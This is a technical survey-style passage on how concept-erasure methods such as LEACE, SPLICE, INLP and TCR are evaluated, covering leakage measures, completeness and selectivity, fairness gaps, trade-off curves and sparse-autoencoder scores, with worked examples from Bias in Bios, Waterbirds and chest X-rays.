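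description length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ (probability the current probe gives to the correct label)

The sum covers every label after the first block. If the representation encodes the labels clearly, the probe learns them from a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits to transmit. For ELMo's lowest layer, the real word classes took 173 kilobits and the random labels took 302, which reverses the ranking by accuracy. Voita and Titov also describe a variational version, which also counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. It gave 163 kilobits for the real classes and 267 for the random labels.

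For concept removal, a longer description is better because it means the concept is harder to learn. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) already used the online version this way. Saillenfest and Lemberger used description length and nonlinear probe accuracy to test LEOPARD, a projection method that tries to give the vectors for each concept value the same distribution, not just the same average. Its "cascaded" version applies LEACE first. They compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two methods that use neural networks to spread out the vectors within each concept class. These are the results for gender in Bias in Bios.

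| Method | Gender probe accuracy | Description length (kilobits) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |

The best method depends on which leakage measure is used. FaRM has the longest description but also the highest probe accuracy of the four methods. Cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions has the lowest probe accuracy but a much shorter description. Neither measure can replace the other, because a concept can be slow to learn and still be partly recoverable in the end.

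Description length also stops being informative once it exceeds the length needed to send the labels without a probe. In DIAL, a dataset of 176,000 tweets, the concept is one of two equally common dialects, so sending the labels without a probe would take one bit per tweet, or at most 176 kilobits. Saillenfest and Lemberger report 309 to 336 kilobits after removal. The probe therefore made the encoding longer, perhaps because it had fitted noise and made confident mistakes. Differences in this range are weak evidence of how much dialect information remains, and reporting the no-probe length alongside the results would make that clear.

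### Leakage within each task label

The usual leakage measures pool all examples. He et al. argue for comparing only examples with the same task label, because any difference found among them goes beyond what the task label reveals. They call this conditional leakage and measure it by calculating the AUROC separately for each task label and taking a weighted average.

In the two-number example, LEACE leaves conditional leakage at its maximum. Among waterbirds, the first number is 0.4 on water and 1.6 on land. Among landbirds, it is −1.6 on water and −0.4 on land. Within each bird type, the land pictures always have the higher number, so a linear probe can rank them all above the water pictures, even though the pooled data are linearly guarded.

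He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score for the bird averages *m*₁ for waterbirds and *m*₀ for landbirds, whatever the background. If π₁ is the share of waterbirds among water pictures and π₀ their share among land pictures, the average scores for the two backgrounds are

water: *m*₀ + π₁(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

land: *m*₀ + π₀(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

and they differ by (π₁ − π₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀), or β(*m*₁ − *m*₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. When the labels are correlated, β is not zero, so *m*₁ must equal *m*₀ and the score cannot tell the birds apart on average. A guarded representation that keeps a linear bird signal must therefore let the score vary with the background within at least one bird type.

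SPLINCE, introduced earlier as SPLICE, preserves the covariance with the task label but cannot avoid this, since it also enforces guardedness. A perfect nonlinear method cannot avoid it either, because if the whole representation is independent of the concept, no score computed from it can be both informative about the task and independent of the concept within each task label.

He and colleagues then tested the idea on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the concept is a chest tube, a common treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77 and the ceiling about 0.886. They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which removes the covariance with the concept within each task label but keeps the covariance that follows from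 the diagnosis. The values below are AUROCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

| Measure | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

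LEACE passes the pooled test because 0.804 is below the ceiling, but probes can still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The pooled measure also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, even though their conditional leakage is nearly the same and TC-LEACE preserves the linear task signal much better. After LEACE, the linear classifier was worse at detecting treated collapsed lungs than untreated ones, much as the edited Waterbirds classifier did worst on common combinations.

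Most of the conditional leakage here was nonlinear, which the linear part of the proof does not explain. After LEACE, a linear probe reached only 0.606 within diagnoses, and some of that came from sampling error. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images they released, linear probes scored 0.564 without a collapsed lung and 0.530 with one. With TC-LEACE, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483. The forced linear leakage was therefore real but small, and neither method stopped nonlinear probes. The estimates also rest on few examples of one group, since only 34 images per test fold showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

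On CelebA, conditional AUROC stayed between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE, but it differed from pooled AUROC by only about 0.003 on average. Most of the 85 attribute pairs were weakly correlated, and TC-LEACE reduced the harm to task performance mainly for the strongly correlated ones. Over all pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Benchmarks for spurious concepts are closer to the X-ray case. When labels are balanced and the concept matches the label in 90% of examples, β is 0.8.

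The right measure depends on which inferences are acceptable. For a bird classifier, inferring the usual background from the type of bird is harmless, so leakage within each bird type is more relevant. An employer who wants average scores to be equal for men and women, regardless of occupation, has a reason to prefer global guardedness and may accept the loss in accuracy.

### Completeness and selectivity

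A classifier may be clean, meaning that it ignores the concept, even when a fair probe detects leakage. Leakage means only that a later classifier could learn to use the concept.

Amnesic probing tries to determine whether the current classifier uses a concept. It is a type of causal probing, in which edits can also switch a property to a different value instead of removing it. Such edits can damage other features, as INLP did in clean classifiers, so in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defined two scores for the edit itself. They train "validation probes" on unedited vectors, separately from any probes used for the edit, and choose training examples in which the target property and the other property are independent.

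Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target property. After removal, the validation probe should give each of the property's *k* values the same probability. If δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, then

completeness = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × δ(probabilities after removal, equal probabilities)

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a property it was not meant to affect:

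selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before) / *m*

where *m* is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing cannot earn a high value through selectivity alone.

Suppose a validation probe still gives "water" a probability of 80% after removal. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.3, so completeness is 0.4. If the probability of "waterbird" falls from 90% to 70%, the distance is 0.2, *m* is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.78. Reliability is 0.53.

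Canby and colleagues tested these scores on BERT, which had to choose the verb form in sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door". The target property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table gives each method's scores in BERT's final layer, at the setting with the highest reliability. AlterRep uses the same probe directions as INLP, but it switches singular to plural or the reverse instead of removing the property.

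| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

INLP's low completeness may be due as much to the validation probe as to INLP. The probe was trained only on singular and plural nouns, so a vector with no grammatical number is unlike any in its training data. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and think the problem is the idea of a "nullified" representation rather than any particular method. A leakage probe avoids this problem because it is trained on the edited vectors. A validation probe resembles a classifier's final layer kept from before the edit, while a leakage probe resembles a final layer refitted after it.

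The target of equal probabilities can also be wrong. If 90% of pictures have a land background, a probe with no other information should assign "land" a probability of 90%. The formula would then give a completeness of only 0.2, even after perfect removal. Canby and colleagues recommend using the actual label distribution as the target when the aim is to remove a concept, rather than to study how a network uses it.

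Later work has adopted similar pairs of scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies completeness, selectivity and reliability to the language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but it compares only methods that change a property's value, not methods that remove the property. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear removal method, reports leakage together with "surgicality", a measure based on a control concept that should survive the edit. On one dataset, it removes information about whether a response is safe and checks whether information about helpfulness remains. Such a score covers only the properties chosen for checking, so when the removed concept is spurious, the main-task label should be one of them.

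## Combining removal and accuracy in one result

The method or setting with the least leakage is often not the one with the highest task accuracy, as in the LEOPARD results for Bias in Bios. To rank such results, researchers hold leakage below a limit and compare accuracy, plot the two against each other, or combine them into a single score.

### Comparing accuracy at a fixed leakage

Mathieu Pont and Christoph Garth used a leakage limit in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They trained a logistic-regression probe for the concept on the edited vectors and calculated

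leakage = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the probe's accuracies on the two concept values, so leakage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, however common each value is. The leakage limit was 10%, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 55%. For methods with adjustable settings, they kept only the settings that met the limit on both the training and the validation data. From these, they chose the setting with the highest mean of average and worst-group accuracy on the validation data, and only then looked at the test results.

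Their own method, topological concept representations (TCR), uses task labels as well as concept labels. It measures how much task information disappears when LEACE removes the concept, then trains a small neural network to change the vectors so that less disappears. They call this step TCR-DIS, and any existing removal method can follow it. A variant called TCR-ERA removes the concept without a separate removal method.

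The comparison covered seven existing methods and four datasets. Besides Waterbirds, the datasets were the surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios (concept: gender), tweets that did or did not mention another user (concept: dialect), and toxic or non-toxic online comments from the Jigsaw collection (concept: whether annotators found a reference to gender or sexual orientation). The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random seeds. All the edited classifiers met the leakage limit.

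| Method | Waterbirds | Surgeons and nurses | Tweets | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 56.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 53.3 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| Best existing method | 27.9 | 59.5 | 52.3 | 55.6 |
| TCR-DIS, then LEACE | 74.5 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| TCR-ERA | 71.2 | 86.5 | 55.7 | 57.4 |

Pont and Garth report that adding TCR-DIS to existing methods raised worst-group accuracy by 21.9 points on average. The baseline for this gain is the same methods without TCR-DIS, some of which greatly lowered worst-group accuracy. For example, TCR-DIS followed by LEACE scored 24.6 points higher on average than LEACE alone, but only 11.7 points higher than the unedited classifier.

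The first row of the table is therefore essential. On Waterbirds, all seven existing methods lowered both average and worst-group accuracy on an uncorrelated test set, so by the earlier argument all seven failed. Someone who saw only the methods that met the limit would conclude that INLP was the best of the seven, and might use it. (These results are much worse than those of Holstege and colleagues. Pont and Garth took their vectors from a network trained on general photographs, not on this bird task, and used the original training correlation of 0.95.)

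Two methods can also meet the same leakage limit with one kind of probe but leak different amounts with another. Pont and Garth therefore also measured linear leakage within each task label, and overall leakage with a small neural network. The Waterbirds results, in percent, are as follows.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group | Leakage within each bird type | Nonlinear leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
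| No removal | 89.0 | 56.5 | 85.7 | 79.8 |
| INLP | 85.2 | 27.9 | 60.6 | 71.0 |
| LEACE | 85.7 | 13.7 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
| KRaM | 78.4 | 9.1 | 44.6 | 40.7 |
| TCR-DIS, then LEACE | 88.5 | 74.5 | 60.8 | 78.6 |
| TCR-ERA | 89.7 | 71.2 | 51.9 | 65.8 |

KRaM has the lowest worst-group accuracy, but it also removed far more of the background than the other methods, and the comparison does not account for this. After TCR-DIS and LEACE, a neural network could recover the background almost as well as before removal. Pont and Garth acknowledge that their results concern task performance at matched linear leakage and do not guarantee complete removal.

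The limit does not even cover every linear classifier. After TCR-DIS and LEACE, the classifier for surgeons and nurses was right about 94.7% of the test biographies. In 88.5% of those biographies, the person is a male surgeon or a female nurse. Even if all the mistakes fell on these people, at least

88.5% − 5.3% ≈ 83%

of the classifier's answers would match the person's gender in this sense. Guessing "man" for every predicted surgeon and "woman" for every predicted nurse would thus be right at least 83% of the time. On Pont and Garth's own scale, that is a leakage of at least 63%, although their probe found less than 10%.

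Both figures can be correct because linear guardedness does not limit accuracy. The 10% limit is not evidence that an employer's decisions are unrelated to gender.

The choice of leakage limit also matters, because results at a single limit don't show how quickly one method's lead shrinks as the limit is loosened. On the surgeons and nurses data, TCR-ERA led INLP by 27 points in worst-group accuracy when leakage had to stay below 10%. When the limit was about 46%, it led by one point, 85.5% to 84.5%.

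### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve shows the results for many limits at once. Most removal methods have a setting that controls how much they remove, such as the number of rounds in INLP or the number of dimensions kept in LEOPARD. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no number of dimensions is universally best for LEOPARD. The experimenter runs the method at several settings, trains a concept probe and a task classifier on each result, and plots task accuracy against concept accuracy. One method is clearly better than another if its curve is higher at every level of concept accuracy. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much leakage is acceptable.

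Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, used such curves to test a method based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. The part that does the reconstruction also receives the gender label, so the code does not need to contain gender. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (statistical dependence between code and gender)

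and the code replaces the original representation. A larger λ means stronger removal. The method uses no task labels.

They compared it with Obliviator, a nonlinear method that has one version with task labels and one without. The table gives approximate accuracies for Bias in Bios at points where the gender accuracies are similar. Always guessing "male" is right for 53.7% of the biographies.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
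|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

With the unedited BERT vectors, profession accuracy was 80.5%, so bringing gender close to chance cost the autoencoder about 6.5 points.

The gender accuracies are less certain than they look on the curves, because they depend on the probe. Simai and colleagues trained each gender probe three times and kept the highest accuracy, which reduces the risk of understating leakage. When they tried three other probes on the BERT vectors, gender accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 56.8%. With the same three probes on the tweets, dialect accuracy ranged from 52.9% to 57.3%. A shift of two or three points along the horizontal axis would not overturn a lead of 13 points, but it could reverse the order of two curves that lie close together.

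The choice of seed is a weaker part of the procedure. Simai and colleagues ran each configuration with five seeds and plotted the one with the largest total of task accuracy minus concept accuracy. They applied this rule to every method, but it favours methods whose results vary more between seeds. For normally distributed results, for example, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

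A bigger problem is that the vertical axis shows average accuracy, which small groups barely affect. In Bias in Bios, a classifier that stopped recognising rappers altogether would lose at most 0.35 percentage points, too little to see on the curve.

The Waterbirds results show how misleading a curve of average accuracy can be. LEACE would look good on one, since it reduced leakage from 80% to below 10% and average accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. But accuracy in the worst group fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. The worst group must be one of the two waterbird groups, each of which makes up 11% of the test set, because average accuracy could not have exceeded 67% if either landbird group had been that inaccurate. The worst group therefore accounts for about two thirds of the classifier's mistakes.

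Plotting worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis avoids this, and Pont and Garth also drew such curves. With 28 professions and two genders there would be 56 groups, some very small, so it is probably best to show the minimum alongside the average.

### Gaps in true-positive rate

Fairness studies often put a measure of inequality on one axis instead of leakage. The true-positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises. Calculated separately for men and women, it is the same as accuracy within a group. Simai and colleagues combine the differences over all *K* task labels into

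gap = √( (1/*K*) Σ (rate for men − rate for women)² )

with the sum over the labels. Squaring gives large differences more weight. If two professions have differences of 0 and 20 points, the gap is 14.1, while two differences of 10 points give a gap of 10.

A smaller gap may only reflect levelling down. Suppose a classifier recognises these shares of male and female surgeons before and after two different edits:

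| Classifier | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Edit A | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| Edit B | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

Edit A has the smallest gap, but it makes the classifier worse for both men and women. Edit B's gap is four times as large, yet the classifier works better for both groups than it does with edit A. Reporting the lower of the two rates next to the gap would show this.

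Plotting accuracy against the gap also helps. On tweets labelled happy or sad, with dialect as the concept, the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy at a gap of 4 points. Obliviator without task labels barely reached 60%. Always answering "happy" would give 54.6% accuracy and a gap of zero, so a small gap at 60% accuracy is a weak result.

Papers may use "the gap" to mean different quantities. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, surveyed the measures in use and found that they differ in their basic unit, in how they combine the groups within a label, and in how they combine the labels. The unit can be the rate itself, its distance from the average rate, or its ratio to that average. With two groups, the mean distance of their rates from the average is half the difference between the rates, so the same classifier can have a gap of 10 points in one paper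 and 20 in another. Han and colleagues ask researchers to state all three choices and the size of every group. When the aim is to protect the worst-off group, they recommend using the rates themselves and taking the lowest.

A gap in the classifier's results also cannot be used as a measure of leakage, or vice versa. Han and colleagues cite work from 2021 that found no reliable correlation between bias in the geometry of text representations and unequal performance on tasks.

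### Distance and area scores

A curve does not say which method is best when curves cross, and a paper with many datasets may need a single number per method. One option is the distance to an ideal point that combines the best task performance with the best fairness. Han and colleagues call this the Utopia point. With leakage in place of unfairness, the distance is

√( (best accuracy − accuracy)² + (leakage − lowest possible leakage)² )

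For BERT on Bias in Bios, the ideal point could combine the 80.5% profession accuracy of the unedited vectors with the 53.7% gender accuracy of a constant guess. The autoencoder's distance from this point is then √(6.5² + 2.3²) ≈ 6.9. Obliviator's distance is 19.6 with task labels and 24.6 without them.

These distances rank the methods in the same order as the curves, but when methods are closer, the order can depend on the units. Suppose method A loses 6 points of task accuracy and leaves a balanced concept accuracy of 54%, while method B loses 7.5 points and leaves 51%. Measured in balanced accuracy, the distances are 7.2 for A and 7.6 for B, so A ranks higher. On Pont and Garth's scale, which doubles the distance from chance, they are 10.0 for A and 7.8 for B, so B ranks higher. The formula gives a point on each axis equal weight, so rescaling one axis changes its weight relative to the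 other.

The ideal point may also be impossible to reach. In the test set of surgeons and nurses, 13.0% of the men and 89.5% of the women are nurses. If a classifier's answers are independent of gender, it must call the same share *p* of men and women nurses. It is then wrong about at least |*p* − 0.130| of the men and |*p* − 0.895| of the women. Men make up 41% of the test set, so

error ≥ 0.41 × |*p* − 0.130| + 0.59 × |*p* − 0.895|

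The right-hand side is smallest at *p* = 0.895, where it is about 31%. A classifier whose answers are independent of gender can therefore be at most about 69% accurate on these data, even if it recognises every profession perfectly. The unedited classifier reached 96.8%, so any method that achieved independence would be at least 28 points from an ideal point at 96.8% accuracy and full independence. Most of that distance would reflect the dataset rather than the method, so such distances should not be averaged or compared across datasets with different correlations.

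Another limitation of the distance is that it measures only one setting of each method, so the result depends on how the researcher chose that setting. Han and colleagues found that papers use inconsistent criteria for this choice, and proposed comparing methods by the area under the trade-off curve, which doesn't require choosing a single setting.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a version of this score. It takes a method's accuracy and fairness violation at several settings and drops every setting that another one beats on both. It then adds a constant classifier, which always predicts the most common label and so has no violation, and connects the remaining points with straight lines. The score is the area between this curve and the constant classifier's accuracy, up to a chosen maximum violation, divided by the area available in that range. An optional penalty changes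 how much weight different violations get.

For measures such as the gap, a user can get the accuracy and score at any point on the straight line between a classifier and a constant answer by switching at random between the two.

The choice of maximum violation can change which method has the larger area. Suppose method A is 72% accurate whatever gap is allowed, while method B's accuracy rises steadily from 60% at a gap of zero to 80% at a gap of 10 points and then stays there. With a maximum of 10 points, A has the larger area because its accuracy averages 72% and B's averages 70%. With a maximum of 20 points, B has the larger area because its average rises to 75%. Someone who can accept a gap of only 2 points should choose A in either case, since B is only 64% accurate at that gap. The area can still favor B because it includes accuracy at larger gaps, which this person would not accept.

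### A score for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also remove concepts with sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's representation into many parts that people can try to interpret one by one. For a representation *x*, the autoencoder calculates

*z* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where σ is a nonlinear function. The list *z* is usually longer than *x*, but training keeps most of its numbers at zero while making the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. The numbers in *z* are called latents. Ideally, each stands for one recognisable feature, such as a female pronoun, and setting it to zero removes that feature and nothing else.

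SHIFT, a procedure proposed by Marks and colleagues, uses latents to repair a biased classifier. The researcher trains a classifier on data in which the task label and a spurious concept always go together, such as data with only male professors and female nurses. A person then inspects the latents that influence the classifier and sets to zero those they judge unrelated to the task. The repair doesn't require examples of female professors or male nurses, but testing the result does.

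*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, turns this idea into a score called spurious correlation removal (SCR). As Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes it, the test trains a deliberately biased probe and sets to zero the latents most associated with the spurious concept. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula:

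SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy is that of a probe trained on data without the bias. The score is meaningful only if all three accuracies come from the same test data, in which the correlation does not hold. A score of 1 means that removal closed the whole gap to the unbiased probe, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means that removal made the probe less accurate.

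Unlike the spuriousness score, SCR measures a change in the classifier, but it too combines different faults. The invented example below has four groups of equal size. The usual groups are male professors and female nurses, and the other groups are female professors and male nurses.

| Probe | Usual groups | Other groups | Average | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 98% | 22% | 60% | 0 |
| Edit 1 | 95% | 55% | 75% | 0.5 |
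| Edit 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Trained without bias | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Edit 1 left much of the bias in place, while edit 2 removed all of it but damaged the information about professions. Both score 0.5, although worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher after edit 2. The score also becomes unstable when the original bias is small. If the biased probe is 85% accurate and the best is 90%, a one-point error in the accuracy after removal changes the score by 0.2.

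SAEBench uses the score to rate the autoencoder rather than the edited probe. *Feature Hedging* (2025) interprets a high value as a sign that the latents represent separate concepts. Chanin tested the score's reliability and concluded that researchers should not use it to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

He first ran the test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With 10 latents set to zero, the mean score was 0.174, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by at least 0.031 to be told apart reliably from one run each. With 500 latents, the mean was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086. This noise alone would be manageable, since averaging several runs reduces it.

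The score's trend during training is a more serious problem. Chanin trained four autoencoders and measured the score at 28 points as they trained. With 500 latents set to zero, the score fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. With 10 latents set to zero, it fell for two of the four. He also trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features he knew. When the test removed many latents, autoencoders that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower. The SAEBench version of the test uses only two datasets, which may contribute to the problem.

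An earlier paper, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), reports that a short extra round of training improved one type of autoencoder on two other tests but notably lowered its SCR score. It suggests there may be a trade-off between different interpretability goals. A simpler explanation, based on Chanin's results, is that the score can fall while an autoencoder improves.

His criticism does not apply in the same way to someone who only wants to know whether removing certain latents made a particular classifier less biased. For that purpose, the accuracies in the formula are ordinary test results, and reporting them separately for each group would distinguish edit 1 from edit 2.

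## How the test procedure changes the verdict

A removal method can pass or fail the same measure depending on choices made outside the method. The experimenter decides whether to refit the final layer, when to stop removal, which data to tune on and which other methods to compare it with.

### Refitted and frozen classifiers

Holstege and colleagues removed gender from BERT's last layer on the full Bias in Bios dataset, then tested each edit twice, once with the original final layer frozen and once with a refitted one. They tested LEACE, spectral attribute removal (SAL) and their own method, SPLICE. For a binary concept, SAL projects out the difference between the average vectors of the two concept values. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs. In the last two columns, all 28 professions count equally.

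| Method | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, refitted | Mean over professions, frozen | Mean over professions, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 81.3 | 81.6 | 65.5 | 72.9 |
| SAL | 78.4 | 81.5 | 62.2 | 72.3 |
| LEACE | 81.1 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 72.7 |
| SPLICE | 81.1 | 81.6 | 65.2 | 73.1 |

SAL lowered accuracy by 3.0 points with the frozen layer, about 13 times the standard error of the difference, but by only 0.1 points with the refitted layer, which is well within the noise. The edited vectors still contained the information about professions, but the frozen layer's weights no longer fit them.

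In the first row, refitting without any removal raised the mean over professions by 7.4 points. Comparing the refitted LEACE classifier with the original network would therefore suggest that LEACE gained 7.2 points, when it lost 0.2 points compared with refitting alone.

### SPLICE and its theorem

SPLICE is a linear projection that has to meet two constraints. If *z* is the representation, *c* the concept label, *y* the task label and *P* the projection matrix, they are

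*P* Cov(*z*, *c*) = 0

*P* Cov(*z*, *y*) = Cov(*z*, *y*)

The first constraint is linear guardedness, which LEACE and SAL also satisfy. The second keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. Many projections meet both, and SPLICE is the one that moves the vectors least. With two binary labels, the constraints are compatible unless the two covariances lie along the same line, because then *P* would have to delete and preserve the same direction.

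After refitting, SPLICE often cannot give better accuracy than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if two projections delete the same directions, and a linear classifier refitted without regularisation has a unique best solution, both projections lead to exactly the same predictions.

The proof is short. When two projections *P*₁ and *P*₂ delete the same directions, they merge the same inputs. An invertible matrix *F* therefore converts one set of edited vectors into the other:

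*P*₂*z* = *F* *P*₁*z*

Any weights *w* for the first set give the same scores as the weights (*F*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* for the second. Both sets allow the same classifiers, so training without a penalty on the weights finds the same best one.

The two-number example used earlier for leakage makes this concrete. Bird and background are each +1 or −1 and match in 80% of pictures. All three methods leave only one quantity,

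*s* = bird − 0.6 × background

but they place it along different directions. The table shows the edited vectors, the output of a frozen layer with weights (1, 2), and the squared length of the shortest weights that would give a refitted layer the score *s*.

| Method | Edited vector | Output of the frozen layer | Squared weight length for score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (*s*, 0) | *s* | 1.00 |
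| SAL | (0.74*s*, −0.44*s*) | −0.15*s* | 1.36 |
| SPLICE | (1.56*s*, 0.94*s*) | 3.44*s* | 0.30 |

The quantity *s* is positive for every waterbird and negative for every landbird, so a refitted layer can classify every picture correctly after any of the three edits. The frozen layer also does so after LEACE or SPLICE, but after SAL the sign flips and it misclassifies every picture.

Regularisation breaks the tie for a different reason. It penalises large weights, and a classifier needs larger weights to use a signal that a projection has shrunk. In this example, the task signal incurs the smallest penalty with SPLICE. Holstege and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios by fixing the penalty at several strengths. At the weakest, 0.0001, they could no longer distinguish SPLICE from LEACE or SAL.

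The theorem also requires a unique best solution. If a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss. Training then tends towards the solution with the widest margin, as Kumar and colleagues note. The margin depends on distances between vectors, which the projections change, so the projections can give different results even without a penalty. The theorem also doesn't cover INLP, RLACE or JSE, which generally delete different directions.

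### SPLICE as the correlation rises

Holstege and colleagues then tested SPLICE with a regularised refit at controlled correlations between the task label and the concept. On Bias in Bios, the task was to distinguish professors from everyone else. They trained BERT on 75,000 biographies, half of them of professors, and raised the match between "professor" and "male" from 0.5 to 0.9. On a multilingual toxicity dataset, the task was to recognise toxic comments, and the concept was the comment's language (English, German or French). In both test sets, the label and the concept were uncorrelated.

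On both datasets, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL as the correlation rose, both on average and in the worst group. At a match of 0.9 on Bias in Bios, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by design.

All three methods delete the same directions, so by the theorem they leave the same linear information about professors. SPLICE's lead therefore shows only that a regularised classifier can use this information more easily after SPLICE. On the full dataset with 28 professions, the lead disappeared even with a regularised refit. Holstege and colleagues suggest this is because gender is less strongly related to profession there.

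The toxicity results also come from a small test set of 800 comments in six groups, or about 133 per group if the groups are equal. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of one group's accuracy in a single run is then about 3.5 percentage points.

### Frozen language models

Holstege and colleagues also tested the three projections on Llama language models without refitting the final layer. They gave the models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the facts.

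They measured both influences with a regression on prompts in which the two scores were uncorrelated. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no influence.

| Model and score | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
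| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the stereotype's influence, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction. The target is 1 rather than zero, so SPLICE's values are the lowest but not the best.

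The ranking on factual influence depends on the goal. If more influence is better, SPLICE wins on all three models. If the edit should leave it unchanged, LEACE does better on both Llama 2 models. On the 7B model, LEACE divided the factor by 1.3, while SPLICE multiplied it by 1.5. On Llama 3, SPLICE lowered the factor but stayed closer to the original value than LEACE did.

The measured difference between two methods can also depend on how many layers are edited. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last five layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual factor was almost the same for SPLICE (15.1) and LEACE (14.4). When they edited the last nine, it was 78.2 for SPLICE and 26.1 for LEACE.

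In Winobias, the model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery." Half of the prompts contradict the gender stereotype for the profession. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other projections on two of the three models, especially on those prompts. On Llama 2 7B, however, accuracy fell as SPLICE edited more layers, possibly because it had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions at once.

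Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when preserving this covariance helps. They also warn that SPLICE can distort the vectors, because it prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping changes small. In the bird example, when bird and background match in 95% of pictures, SPLICE moves a waterbird on land from (1, −1) to (10, 9), because the rare mismatched pictures must account for half of the covariance with the bird label.

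### When to stop

INLP removes directions one at a time, so any test of it also tests the rule for when to stop. One rule is to stop when main-task accuracy drops, which should prevent INLP from destroying the task features.

In the synthetic-text test of Kumar and colleagues, INLP made a clean classifier rely on sentence length before its accuracy began to drop. Accuracy detects this kind of reliance late because a classifier can start using a concept without changing any of its answers.

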